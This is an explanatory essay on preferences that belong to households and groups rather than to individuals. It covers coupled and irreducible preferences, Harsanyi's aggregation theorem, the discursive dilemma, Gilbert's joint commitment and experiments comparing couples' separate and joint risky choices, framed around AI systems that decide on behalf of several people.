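# Aligning AI decisions with preferences that exist only at the household or group level

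## What does it mean for a preference to belong to a group?

When people make decisions as members of a household, team or group of friends, some of their preferences are about the combination of outcomes rather than any one person's share. Parents may want both children at one school and care less about which school it is. A couple may need exactly one of them at home in the evening. A research team may have no use for a machine unless it also gets the data to run on it. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied such preferences, which matter for AI systems that choose on behalf of several people. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on machine learning from human preferences, gives the example of an AI assistant that helps a family plan a vacation and must combine what the different members want. The simplest approach is to ask about each person separately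 and add up the answers. This works for some preferences but cannot work for others, however carefully the designers choose the questions and score the answers.

### Preferences, utilities and joint outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y", and allows the agent to be an individual or a collective. A utility function represents preferences with numbers, giving one option a higher number than another exactly when the agent prefers it. If only the order of the numbers matters, the utility is ordinal, and any other numbers in the same order would work as well. If the sizes of the gaps also matter, the utility is cardinal, and a ranking is not enough to establish it. The usual method is to see which gambles a person would accept in place of a sure thing.

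When a decision affects several people, the things to compare are joint outcomes. A joint outcome fully describes what happens to every member of the group, such as "child 1 at school A, child 2 at school B", or AB for short.

Preference elicitation is any way of finding out what people want, from surveys and ranked lists to pairwise comparisons. The results depend heavily on whether the question describes a whole joint outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who prefers having a dog to having a cat could also have both, so the statement can mean several things. "Would you prefer school A or school B for your older child?" is similarly ambiguous because it doesn't specify where the younger child goes. Some authors hold that people construct their overall preferences when asked. If they are right, a badly framed question can shape people's preferences as well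 as miss part of them.

### Two children and two schools

Suppose a family has two children, and for each child school A scores 2 and school B scores 1. The family adds 6 if both children attend the same school. There are four possible combinations of placements.

| Joint outcome | Child 1 | Child 2 | Bonus for sharing | Value to the family | Separate scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
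| BB | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| AB | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| BA | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A group's preference is separable if scoring each member's own outcome and adding the scores reproduces it. Otherwise it is coupled, meaning that the value of one member's outcome depends on another's. The joint utility then contains an interaction term, a part that depends on two or more members' outcomes at once.

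The family's preference is coupled, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose that some separate scores did reproduce the family's values, with f for the first child and g for the second. Then:

- AA + BB = f(A) + g(A) + f(B) + g(B)
- AB + BA = f(A) + g(B) + f(B) + g(A)

The right-hand sides contain the same four terms, so the two sums would have to be equal. But AA and BB add up to 18, while AB and BA add up to 6, a difference of 12, or twice the bonus. So no choice of f and g can satisfy the equations.

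One might object that the result depends on the particular numbers. If utility is only ordinal, 10, 8, 3 and 3 carry no more information than any other numbers in the same order, and adding them up means little. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* (multiple criteria decision making), show that the same ranking can be represented by adding or by multiplying. One reply is that the sizes of the numbers can have meaning. With these values, the parents would be indifferent between BB for certain and a gamble with a 5/7 chance of AA and a 2/7 chance of a split, because 10 × 5/7 + 3 × 2/7 = 8.

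The other reply needs no numbers. If the second child is at A, the family prefers A for the first child, since AA beats BA, so the first child's score for A must be higher than the score for B. If the second child is at B, the family prefers B for the first child, since BB beats AB, so the score for B must be higher. Both cannot be true. The family's preferences violate a condition that Bouyssou and Pirlot call independence, which says that whatever two options have in common should make no difference to which of them a person prefers. They describe it as almost universally accepted in their field but easy to violate. Most gourmets violate it by preferring red wine with beef and white wine with fish.

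Suppose school A has only one place left, so AA is impossible. A system that scores the children separately computes 3 for either split and 2 for BB, so it sends one child to each school. The family gets an outcome worth 3, when BB would have been worth 8. Nobody would have noticed the problem while A had two places, because the separate scores also ranked AA first. Better separate scores would not help. Any scores that rank AA above both splits must favour A for each child, and so also rank both splits above BB. Scores that favour B for each child would get the one-place case right, but they would choose BB even when A had room for both.

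Whether the family's ranking is separable depends on the size of the bonus. With a bonus of 0.5 instead of 6, AA is worth 4.5, BB 2.5 and each split 3. The utilities still fail the addition test, because AA and BB sum to 7 while the two splits sum to 6. But the plain scores of 2 and 1 put all four outcomes in the right order, so the ranking is separable even though the utilities are not. With one place left at A, the family would itself choose the split. The threshold in this example is a bonus of 1, the difference between the two schools for one child. Above it, the family would rather give up the better school for one child than separate the children.

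Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many authors attribute such failures to a poor description of the options. On this view, the analyst should add an attribute, "together or apart", worth 6 points, and the scores add up again. *Daycare Matching with Siblings* (Kuno, Moriwaki and Takenami, 2026) does much the same for families in the Japanese city of Koriyama. It adds up the children's separate utilities and, if the children attend different daycares, subtracts a fixed penalty and a further amount for extra travel. (A penalty for splitting and an equal bonus for sharing produce the same ranking.) This is a sensible way to build a model, but the new attribute belongs to neither child, so a system that collects scores child by child will miss it. On Koriyama's application form, a family that does not insist on a single daycare can indicate whether it prefers AB to BB, the comparison in the example,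 only in a free-text box.

### Where coupling comes from

Coupling has at least four sources, and they call for different information.

**Complementary outcomes.** One member's outcome can be worth more when combined with another's. For example, many people value an evening off more if their partner has the same evening off. *Togetherness in the Household* (Cosaert, Theloudis and Verheyden, 2023) found, using Dutch data from 2009 to 2012, that households would pay €1.20 an hour, about a tenth of the average wage, to turn private leisure into joint leisure, and €2.10 an hour to turn private childcare into joint childcare.

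**Shared constraints.** For the parents of a small child, a late meeting causes little trouble if the other parent is at home and a great deal if not, so the couple does best when their outcomes differ. In a household with one car, both partners may want the car at eight o'clock, each for reasons that have nothing to do with the other. Their preferences are separate, but the single car limits which outcomes are possible. A system that knows there is only one car can safely add the partners' separate scores and give the car to whoever gains more from it.

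Learning those scores is the harder problem. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) examines groups in which some combinations of individual outcomes are infeasible. When few combinations remain, several utilities over a person's own outcomes fit the same preferences, and they can rank those outcomes differently. Suppose the only possibilities are that Ana drives and Ben takes the bus, or the reverse. If Ana prefers to be the one who drives, we can't tell from her choice whether she likes driving or wants Ben to take the bus.

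**Members' concern for one another.** *Aggregation* calls preferences about what other people receive "nosy" and preferences about only a person's own share "private". Nosy preferences are not always coupled. If a grandmother enjoys each grandchild's present separately, her preference can be added up one child at a time. If she wants the presents to be equal, her preference is coupled, because the right present for one child depends on what the other gets.

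A system that learns from comparisons can also easily miss a person's concern for equality. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a person who must give a good either to a relative or to a non-relative in each of two equally likely situations. The person puts more weight on equality than on favouring family, possibly far more. Yet a separable model that includes only the family priority fits the person's comparisons perfectly, and a system that follows this model gives the good to the relative every time. A perfect fit is therefore weak evidence that the person's preferences are separable.

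**Positions adopted by agreement.** Sugden (2000), in *Team Preferences*, describes how his family plans a summer holiday from common understandings about what "we" prefer: self-catering accommodation to hotels, hotels to campsites, and walks of about six miles to much shorter or longer ones. These understandings save a lot of discussion. They also make each member's outcome depend on the others', since a hotel room for one is not much use when everyone else is in a cottage. *Modelling collective belief* proposes that a group believes something when its members have jointly accepted it, whether or not most of them believe it privately, and suggests that group preference is analogous. If so, agreement, unlike the other three sources, may give the group a preference that its members lack.

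### Coupled and irreducible preferences

Suppose the two parents in the school example fill in forms in separate rooms, and each values the four joint outcomes at 10, 8, 3 and 3. Their preference is coupled, but it doesn't exist only at the group level, because each parent holds all of it. An interviewer could learn it from either parent, as long as the questions covered joint outcomes.

An irreducible group preference is one that the members' own preferences do not determine, even when those preferences cover whole joint outcomes. The test is whether the group's preference could differ while the members' rankings and the aggregation rule stayed the same. The aggregation rule turns several people's preferences into one group ranking or choice, and two families with identical members may choose differently just because one takes turns and the other votes. List makes the same point about public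 opinion in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*: individual attitudes determine the aggregate only once the rule is fixed. An irreducible preference can still depend on the members. On List's account, even the attitudes of courts and companies, the least reducible kind he discusses, depend on what members think about a range of connected questions and on what they contribute in other ways.

Group preferences that reduce to the members' preferences are easy to confuse with those that don't. Gilbert (2001), in *Collective preferences, obligations, and rational choice*, notes that people can naturally speak of an ideal walk on rougher paths "than we prefer as a family", and that one can imagine a family in which each member prefers something other than what the family prefers. Such a preference may be irreducible, but it may also have a more ordinary explanation. The family's walk may be a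 compromise that is everybody's second choice. Or the speaker's ideal may be a walk alone, and she too would pick the well-marked path with a six-year-old along. In both cases, the members' rankings of outcomes for the whole family still determine what the family prefers. In a clear case of an irreducible preference, every member would rank the rough path higher for the whole family, all things considered, while the family as such still preferred the marked one. Philosophers disagree about whether groups have preferences of that sort.

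The two kinds of group preference call for different solutions. A system that asks about one member's outcome at a time will miss coupling, but it can fix this by asking the same people better questions. An irreducible preference would not appear even in a complete record of what each member prefers, so the system would need other information about the group, such as its agreements or how it reaches decisions.

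Evidence that a preference is coupled is therefore not evidence that it is irreducible. The Dutch figures on joint leisure are good evidence of coupling, but Cosaert and colleagues obtained them by extending the collective model of the household, which gives each spouse separate preferences. In Koriyama, households reported the preferences, so the penalty that Kuno and colleagues estimate for a split assignment leaves open whether the mother and father would each have reported the same thing if the city had asked them separately.

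## Can group preferences be reduced to the preferences of members?

Reductionists hold that a group's preferences come down to facts about its members. They can accept everything in the previous section about coupling. If a family cares about where both children go, then each parent's utility should cover both children at once, and the family's ranking will follow from the parents'. The argument has three premises:

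1. Each member can rank whole joint outcomes, and the ranking can reflect anything the member cares about, including fairness, company and what the others want.
2. The group's ranking depends on nothing except these individual rankings, or the utilities behind them.
3. Some definite rule leads from the members' utilities to the group's ranking.

If all three premises are true, anyone who knew the members' utilities and the rule could work out what the group prefers, and a separate group preference would explain nothing more. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise.

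### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The best-known result on the reductionist side comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, who proved that under certain conditions the rule must be a weighted sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a plain account of the conditions, which concern gambles over outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves:

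- Each member's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The member can compare any two gambles, the comparisons are transitive, adding the same chance of a third gamble to both sides never reverses a preference, and small enough probabilities can offset even very good or bad outcomes.
- The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- The group respects unanimity, a condition known as the Pareto principle. If every member finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group, and if some member also finds it better, the group finds it better too.

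It follows that a weighted sum can represent the group's preferences:

U(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

Here x is an outcome, uᵢ is member i's utility, aᵢ is that member's positive weight, and b is a constant that does not affect the ranking. Harsanyi originally assumed only that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, which allows zero or negative weights.

The formula adds across people, which is easy to confuse with adding across outcomes. Suppose the parents in the earlier two-school example disagree. The mother has the same utilities as before. The father scores each child separately, with 5 for school A and 2 for school B, and doesn't mind a split.

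| Joint outcome | Mother | Father | Equal weights | Father counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| BB | 8 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| AB or BA | 3 | 7 | 10 | 17 |

With equal weights, the family's utilities for AA and BB add up to 32, and those for the two splits add up to 20. The difference of 12 is the mother's interaction term, which carries over unchanged into the family's utility. So the theorem is compatible with coupled preferences, provided that each parent's utility covers both children.

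The family's preference would conflict with the Pareto principle if the children took the parents' place in the formula and each cared only about their own school. Compare a coin toss between AA and BB with a coin toss between AB and BA. Each child has an even chance of each school either way, so the Pareto principle would require the family to be indifferent, but the mother values the first toss at 9 and the second at 3. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof relies on a similar pair of gambles, in which Ann and Bob each care about their own piece of fruit. They also assume that any outcome for Ann can occur with any outcome for Bob, but note that the theorem holds without this assumption, although the algebra is harder and the weights may not be unique.

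The table also shows that the family's choice can depend on how the parents are weighted. If AA is unavailable, the family picks BB under equal weights but a split when the father's utility counts double. The theorem guarantees that some weights exist but doesn't specify them, and they change whenever someone rescales a parent's utility. Even with perfect information about both parents' utilities, a system couldn't determine from those alone whether the family prefers BB or a split.

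The theorem also cannot settle whether irreducible preferences exist, because the Pareto principle assumes away cases like the family walk, in which every member prefers the rough path but the family prefers the marked one. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) relaxes that assumption. If the group may go against its members' unanimous preference, but never by more than ε on its own utility scale, its utility stays within ε/2 of some weighted sum of theirs. If a family meets the other conditions, its utility can therefore be far from every such sum only if the family overrides a unanimous preference by a large margin.

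The other conditions are also open to doubt. Suppose school A has one place left and the parents are indifferent about which child gets it. They may still prefer tossing a coin to picking a child, because a toss is fair. Expected utility theory rules this out, since a toss between two equally good outcomes is worth as much as either. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that critics have questioned whether the axioms should apply to an overall ranking. A reductionist can reply that "decided by a fair toss" is part of the outcome, which makes the list of outcomes longer. Members may also be unable to compare some outcomes. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, show that a generalised version of the theorem still holds, but it yields a set of weighted sums instead of just one. Much of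 the literature that Greaves discusses concerns whether the sum measures total well-being, but group preferences can be reduced to members' preferences without settling that question.

A more practical difficulty is that the theorem assumes everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two men who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns utility 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both prefer to fight, but only because their beliefs contradict each other. The sum of their utilities is −4 whoever wins, compared with 0 for no duel. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that a unanimous preference should bind the group only when its members agree on the probabilities. With that restriction, the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities,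 and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. The reduction then requires separate records of what each person wants and what each person believes.

### How a firm gets its appetite for risk

Business strategy researchers often treat a firm as a unitary actor, a single decision-maker with one utility function. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, object that a firm is a coalition of people with different and often conflicting goals. They also reject the usual fix, averaging the members' utilities, because it is unclear what real decision process, if any, would produce that average.

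Csaszar and Eklund's alternative has three steps. First, each member judges a project of value x with some random error and approves it if its utility seems positive, so the member's utility determines a probability of approval. Second, the firm's decision structure combines these probabilities. If everyone must approve, the firm's probability of approval is the product of the members' probabilities. If one approval is enough, it is the probability that at least one member approves. Third, they find the utility function that would lead a single person, with the same kind of random error, to approve projects at the same rate as the firm. If F turns utilities into probabilities and G combines them, the firm's utility is F⁻¹(G(F(u₁(x)), …, F(uₙ(x)))).

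With two members, the result under unanimity is close to the lowest of the first member's utility, the second's, and their sum. If one approval is enough, it is close to the highest of the three. In one example, the members' utilities are 5 + x and −5 + 3x, both straight lines, so neither member is averse to risk. The firm considers a bet that either gains or loses 10. To accept, it needs a 73% chance of winning under unanimity, but only 11% if one approval is enough. By the same arithmetic, the members on their own would need 25% and 58%. Under both structures, the firm's attitude to risk therefore falls outside the range of its members' attitudes.

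The method also works when members want opposite things. Csaszar and Eklund imagine an academic department in which one faction prefers theorists, the other prefers empiricists, and every appointment needs unanimity. The department acts as if it liked candidates in the middle, though it approves even the most appealing ones only about 20% of the time. No member prefers the middle, but the members' utilities and the voting rule fully explain the department's apparent preference. The fact that no member shares a group's preference is therefore poor evidence that the preference is irreducible.

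At a 65% chance of winning, the firm's derived utility function gives the bet an expected value of −4.25, so the firm turns it down. But if the members voted on the bet itself, both would almost certainly approve, since its expected utility is 8 for one and 4 for the other. The derived function matches the members' votes on projects with a known value but can mispredict their votes on gambles. A unanimity rule therefore has to specify what the members vote on. Csaszar and Eklund leave the question of whether real groups follow the predicted pattern to laboratory experiments.

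### A family votes on whether to move

What a group votes on can affect its decision even without gambles. Suppose a mother, father and daughter agree to move to another city if both the new job and the schools there are good, and otherwise to stay.

| | The job is good | The schools are good | We should move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Father | Yes | No | No |
| Daughter | No | Yes | No |
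| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's views are consistent, but a majority of the family accepts each of the two conditions for moving while a majority rejects moving. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The family stays if it votes directly on whether to move, but moves if it votes on the two conditions and draws the conclusion from them.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown that the problem extends beyond majority voting. As List explains, a group that acts as an agent needs consistent and complete judgements on connected questions. Except in special cases, no rule can guarantee such judgements while making the group's view on each question depend only on the members' views on that question. To stay consistent, the group must sometimes overrule its members on one question because of their views on others. List calls this "supervenience without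 reducibility". The members' attitudes and contributions together determine the group's attitudes, but the group's view on a given question need not follow from the members' views on that question alone.

In more extreme cases, the group makes a decision that every member opposes. Chant, Hindriks and Preyer, in *Beyond the Big Four and the Big Five*, describe a singing contest in which a three-person jury scores voice, technique and talent. A singer can have a high average on all three although no juror scores him highly on all three, so the jury accepts a finalist whom every juror would have rejected. The same thing can happen to the family if affordable rents become a third condition for moving and each person doubts a different condition. Each condition then passes by two votes to one, so a family that votes on the conditions will move even though all three people oppose it.

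This violates the Pareto principle and meets the previous section's test for an irreducible preference. Suppose a second family uses the same rule, but its members doubt all three conditions. Everyone in both families would rather stay than move, yet the first family moves and the second stays, so the members' rankings and the rule together do not determine whether a family moves.

The members' beliefs do determine the result, however, so a reductionist who records beliefs as well as preferences can predict it exactly. All three people in the first family want to move if the conditions hold, and they disagree only about whether they do. Beliefs also make other decision rules possible. Under Gilboa and colleagues' approach, the family would pool its members' probabilities. In the three-condition case, if each person is certain that one condition fails, the pooled probability that all three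 hold is zero, and the family stays.

Some philosophers think the conflict between group and members is less sharp than it looks. Chant and colleagues report an argument by Abe Roth that if each member has good reason of their own to back a consistent group decision, such as avoiding a penalty for an inconsistent one, then the members give up nothing by going along with it. Paul Weirich argues that individuals can tolerate an occasional inconsistency in the group without being irrational. That seems right while a family is only talking about moving, but it is harder to accept once the family has to give the employer and the schools an answer.

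### "We want" and "each of us wants"

The simplest reductionist theory is the summative account, on which a group has an attitude if all or most of its members have it. A more careful version adds that this must be common knowledge, meaning that the members know it, know that the others know it, and so on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives a counterexample from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. A company's dress code committee and phone system committee happen to have the same members. Every member thinks spandex is unsuitable for the office, and this is common knowledge among them. The dress code committee may well believe that spandex is unsuitable, while the phone committee has no such belief. Similarly, a couple who run a shop together might have different preferences as a household and as a business.

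Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, argues that "We want to win" can mean that the speakers are jointly committed to winning, rather than that both of them want to win. People create a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness for it and all of them know this. Saying "Shall we dance?" and answering "Yes! Let's" is enough to create one. The parties must then act together as a single body with that goal would. By default, none of them can cancel the commitment alone, and each has the standing to demand that the others conform and to rebuke them if they don't. Gilbert calls people committed in this way a "plural subject", and stresses that she does not mean a new centre of consciousness.

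Her account makes sense of the family walk. Suppose the family agreed in spring to keep to marked paths. By autumn each member privately thinks the rough path would be better for everyone, but nobody has said so. On Gilbert's view, the family's preference for marked paths can stand until the members drop it together. If the father sets off up the rough path, the others can object, even though each would like to follow. A family with the same tastes but no agreement would have no such preference. *Modelling collective belief* criticizes social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, for tending to ignore group preferences of this kind.

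In *Joint Commitment*, a review of Gilbert's 2014 book of that name, Miller doubts that joint commitment explains anything. In Gilbert's example, Ned and Olive agree to walk to the top of a hill. On the way, each realises that they won't make it but says nothing. Gilbert holds that they still share the intention to reach the top. Miller replies that neither intends it any longer, and that only an ordinary moral obligation from their agreement remains. He also describes two strangers in adjacent hotel rooms who cannot communicate. Both know that each will get a chocolate bar if both insert a key in a shared machine. Miller argues that they will surely do so without any joint commitment.

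The chocolate example shows at most that people can act together without a joint commitment, not that families lack such commitments. The hill example is the more serious objection because it suggests that an obligation, rather than a preference, outlasts the members' wishes. But a system that plans the family's walks needs information about the agreement in either case, and a survey of what each person now wants will not provide it. Whether the system should act on the agreement is a separate question, especially since Gilbert thinks that even a coerced commitment can be binding.

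### Team reasoning and the Hi-Lo game

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden reached a similar position from game theory. Their standard example is the Hi-Lo game. Two friends have arranged to meet at a café but forgot to say which one, and they can't reach each other. Each gets 2 if both go to the good café, 1 if both go to the bad café, and nothing if they go to different cafés.

It seems obvious that both friends should go to the good café, but the usual theory of rational choice has trouble explaining why. Under this theory, each friend should go wherever the other is going. If Ana expects Ben at the bad café, she should go there, and Ben's choice likewise depends on where he expects her to go. Meeting at either café is therefore a stable outcome, and the friends can't settle on the good one just by asking what each should do given what the other will do.

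Team reasoning replaces the question "What should I do?" with "What should we do?" Each friend ranks the pairs of choices, sees that the best pair is for both to go to the good café, and does their part. An individualist can answer that Ana should go to the good café unless she thinks the chance of finding Ben at the bad one is above two thirds, and that she has no reason to think so. Defenders of team reasoning reply that this still doesn't explain what a rational Ben would do or why Ana should expect him to do it.

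Hi-Lo doesn't contain an irreducible preference, however. Both friends rank the four pairs of choices in the same way, so any rule that respects unanimity will give the two of them that ranking. Their individual preferences don't give them a way to reason from the ranking to a choice. An assistant that advises both friends can avoid this problem by sending them both to the good café. Sugden makes the stronger claim that a team's preferences need not be built out of its members' preferences at all. He supports it with the sort of shared understanding his family had about holidays, which raises the same questions as Gilbert's agreements.

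### What individualists can say in reply

The philosopher Michael Bratman accepts that summative accounts fail but thinks that individual intentions can do the work if they interlock. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his view, two people share an intention to wash the dishes under these conditions:

- Each intends that they wash the dishes together.
- Each intends that this happen because of both their intentions, and by way of plans that fit together.
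- All of this is common knowledge between them.

On Bratman's account, two people can share an intention without having identical plans. Their plans fit if one wants a certain detergent and the other only cares that the water is hot, but they have no shared intention if they insist on different detergents and neither will give way. Critics ask how one person can intend that "we" do something when the other person controls half of it. Bratman replies that people can intend that something happen without doing all of it themselves, as when parents intend that their children go to college. Gilbert objects that interlocking intentions don't account for the right to complain when someone walks off. Bratman replies that any such obligations come from general moral principles about keeping agreements.

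List also doubts that coordination requires plural subjects. He thinks attitudes that every member holds, and that are common knowledge among them, can usually explain it. He adds that people can coordinate just as well on a mistaken belief. A family might go camping every summer because each person believes the others love it, when nobody does. This looks like Gilbert's agreement that has outlived its support, but it should end as soon as one person admits to disliking camping, whereas a joint commitment would hold until everyone agreed to end it.

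Other critics object to group attitudes altogether. Chant and colleagues report Robert Rupert's argument that individual attitudes explain group behavior more simply than group attitudes do, and Kirk Ludwig's that sentences about group actions don't logically imply that group agents exist. List and Pettit themselves accept the strongest point for reductionism, which is that all the members' attitudes, together with the decision procedure, determine the group's attitudes.

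### Which cases survive

The answer therefore depends on what the reduction may use. Some group preferences cannot be reduced to the members' rankings and a rule for combining them, but it is hard to find one that cannot be reduced to everything that is true of the members, including their beliefs, intentions and past agreements.

| Case | What settles the group's preference or choice |
|---|---|
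| Parents who disagree about schools | Their utilities and the weight each carries |
| A firm that requires unanimity | The members' utilities, their errors of judgement, and what they vote on |
| A family that votes on its reasons | The members' beliefs about each reason, and the voting rule |
| An agreement that no member still likes | What they agreed, and whether they have released one another |
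| The Hi-Lo game | The members' rankings settle the preference, and their way of reasoning settles the choice |

The narrow reduction fails for two of the families, the one that votes on its reasons and the one with an old agreement. Gilbert would say that the wide reduction also fails for the agreement, because a joint commitment is more than a collection of individual attitudes. Whether she is right seems to make no difference to anything a system could observe.

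The wide reduction needs a lot of information. Members must rank whole joint outcomes, and the number of these grows quickly, from 25 with two children and five schools to 10,000 with four children and ten schools. A weighted sum also requires knowing how strongly members hold their preferences and how much weight each member carries in the group. Beliefs, the procedure and any agreements still in force must be recorded separately. It may often be easier to ask the group together than to reconstruct its preference from separate interviews, unless people answer differently in each other's company, which experiments with couples can test.

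## Do couples choose together what they choose apart?

Asking a group together saves work only if people give the same answers together as they do alone. Economists have studied this mostly with couples. Some have looked at how families spend money when it moves from one partner to the other, and others have had partners make choices in separate rooms and then together.

### One utility function or two

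Economists have traditionally used the unitary model, which assumes that a household acts as if it had a single utility function. If that were true, either partner could speak for both. The assumption would hold if the partners wanted the same things or if one of them made all the decisions. It could also hold if each had good reason to serve a common goal, as in Gary Becker's theory that even a selfish child will behave well when a generous parent shares out the family's income.

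The model has a testable consequence called income pooling, which means that what a household buys depends on its total income and not on who receives it. An extra £20 a week should lead to the same purchases whether it goes to the husband or the wife.

The main alternative is the collective model, which the economist Pierre-André Chiappori set out in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It gives each partner separate preferences and assumes that they reach an efficient agreement, so they never settle for one option when another would be better for one of them and no worse for the other. In its usual form, the household chooses the option x with the highest value of

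W(x) = λu(x) + (1 − λ)v(x)

Here u and v are the partners' utilities, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the first partner's weight. This is the weighted sum from Harsanyi's theorem, used to describe what households do.

The weight each parent's preferences get can depend on who earns what. In the earlier school example, the mother valued BB at 8 and a split at 3, while the father valued them at 4 and 7. If the mother's weight is λ and the father's is 1 − λ, BB is worth 4 + 4λ to the family and a split is worth 7 − 4λ, so the family chooses BB when λ is above 3/8. If her weight rises with her share of the income, moving income from him to her can change which schools the children attend, even if the family's total income stays the same.

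Failing the income-pooling test is therefore evidence against the unitary model, but a household that passes may still have two sets of preferences. In the survey *Intra-household Experiments*, Munro (2015) points out that the small sums in most experiments are unlikely to change how much weight each partner's preferences carry, so couples who bargain may look as if they pool their winnings.

### Moving money from fathers to mothers

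In the late 1970s, the British government transferred a substantial child allowance to wives. In *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997) found that families then spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. If couples pooled their income, changing who received the allowance should not have affected what they bought.

*Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Hotchkiss, 2005) makes this result less secure by showing that relative spending on women's clothing also rose among childless couples, whom the reform did not affect. Hotchkiss considered several explanations, but none could rule out either bargaining or income pooling.

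A second British reform provided another test of income pooling. Until 2003, tax credits for low-paid families usually came with the main earner's wages. After that, the part meant for children went to the partner who looked after them. Fisher (2014), in *British Tax Credit Simplification, the Intra-household Distribution of Income and Family Consumption*, compared low-income couples with middle-income couples, whom the change was less likely to affect. After the reform, the low-income couples spent relatively more on toys, musical instruments and the home, and less on gambling and holidays. The effects were modest and did not appear in broad categories of spending, but they are hard to reconcile with income pooling.

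Spending records show what a household bought, but not what each partner would have chosen alone. Researchers need an experiment to ask each partner the same question separately and then ask both together.

### Seventy-six couples and a bag of discs

Bateman and Munro, in *An experiment on risky choice amongst households* (2005), recruited 76 couples from Norwich and the surrounding county of Norfolk, England, who had been together for 11 years on average. The partners first went to separate rooms and chose between pairs of lotteries, each of which listed what both of them would win. Still apart, they predicted each other's answers, for 50p per correct guess. Then they chose together as a couple. At the end, each couple drew one question at random and played it for real by taking a numbered disc from a bag of a hundred. People won just under £17 each on average. The experimenters did not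 tell anyone what their partner had chosen alone.

In four of the questions, one option was safer than the other and only one partner's winnings were at risk.

| Safer option | Riskier option | Chose safer apart (partner 1, partner 2) | Chose safer together |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 for partner 1 | 50% chance of £20 and 30% chance of £40 for partner 1 | 50%, 53% | 64% |
| £20 for partner 1 | 60% chance of £40 for partner 2 | 78%, 77% | 94% |
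| 50% chance of £20 for partner 2 | 30% chance of £40 for partner 2 | 54%, 53% | 64% |
| £20 for each partner | £20 for partner 1, and 50% chance of £20 and 30% chance of £40 for partner 2 | 35%, 40% | 44% |

Couples chose the safer option more often together than apart in all four cases. The difference was statistically significant in the first three, though only marginally in the third.

Couples also departed from expected utility theory, which Harsanyi's theorem assumes the group obeys. Under that theory, halving the chance of winning in each of two lotteries should not change which one someone prefers. But 66% of individuals preferred a certain £20 to a 60% chance of £40, and only 43% preferred a 50% chance of £20 to a 30% chance of £40. Couples choosing together showed the same pattern.

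The shift towards caution could occur even if every joint choice matched what at least one partner wanted. If the more cautious partner always gets their way when the two disagree, couples will choose the safer option more often together than each would alone, on average.

### When both partners choose one thing and the couple another

The sharpest test of whether partners' separate preferences explain their joint choices uses cases in which both partners made the same choice apart. When partners disagree, some value of λ will justify either joint choice. But if both prefer x to y, so that u(x) > u(y) and v(x) > v(y), then W(x) > W(y) for every λ from 0 to 1. Every other rule that respects unanimity also rules out y, so a couple that chooses y together is evidence against all of these rules. Every lottery listed both partners' winnings, so a failure to ask about combinations of winnings can't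 explain such a choice.

Munro, Bateman and McNally (2008), in *The family under the microscope*, report on 116 couples, apparently including the original 76. When both partners had chosen the same option separately, the couple chose the other one together 23% of the time on average. In the questions where one option was clearly safer, 40 of these reversals were from the riskier option to the safer one, and 15 were from the safer to the riskier.

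### Mistakes, wrong guesses and blame

Some reversals must be mistakes. A few questions had an obviously worse option, which paid less on some discs and never paid more, and people in the original experiment still chose it just under 6% of the time. Munro and colleagues took 5% as the error rate for the larger sample and found more reversals than chance errors would plausibly explain in ten of eleven sets of questions. But people probably make more mistakes when the options are close. Other experiments suggest error rates of up to 14.6%, and at that rate only three of the eleven sets still have too many reversals.

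A rough calculation shows how much the error rate matters. Suppose a third of couples truly disagree and are equally likely to choose either option together. If every choice, apart or together, has a 5% chance of being a mistake, about 7% of the couples who seem to agree when apart will seem to reverse that choice together. With an error rate of 14.6%, the figure is about 21%, close to the 23% in the experiment. The direction of the reversals is therefore better evidence than their number, since there is no obvious reason why random mistakes would favour the safer option by almost three to one.

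Correcting wrong guesses about each other would not explain why couples became more cautious. It could have if both partners had been taking the gamble to please the other and then discovered by talking that neither wanted it, like the family that goes camping because each person thinks the others love it. Partners did predict each other poorly. They were right 65% of the time, about as often as if they had assumed that their partner would choose as they did. But they did not consistently overestimate or underestimate each other's caution.

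The third possibility is that people behave differently when their partner is watching. Some participants told Bateman and Munro that a "fear of recrimination" affected their joint choices. A partner who argues for a gamble may be blamed if it loses. Munro and colleagues tested a version of this idea with 40 couples. The partners still chose separately, but they sat in the same room and knew they could see each other's answers and winnings. If people are bolder only when their partner won't find out, their separate choices should have become more cautious. Those choices barely changed, and couples were still more cautious when they chose together. However, letting a partner see your answer is different from talking them into a gamble, so fear of blame for a joint decision remains a plausible explanation.

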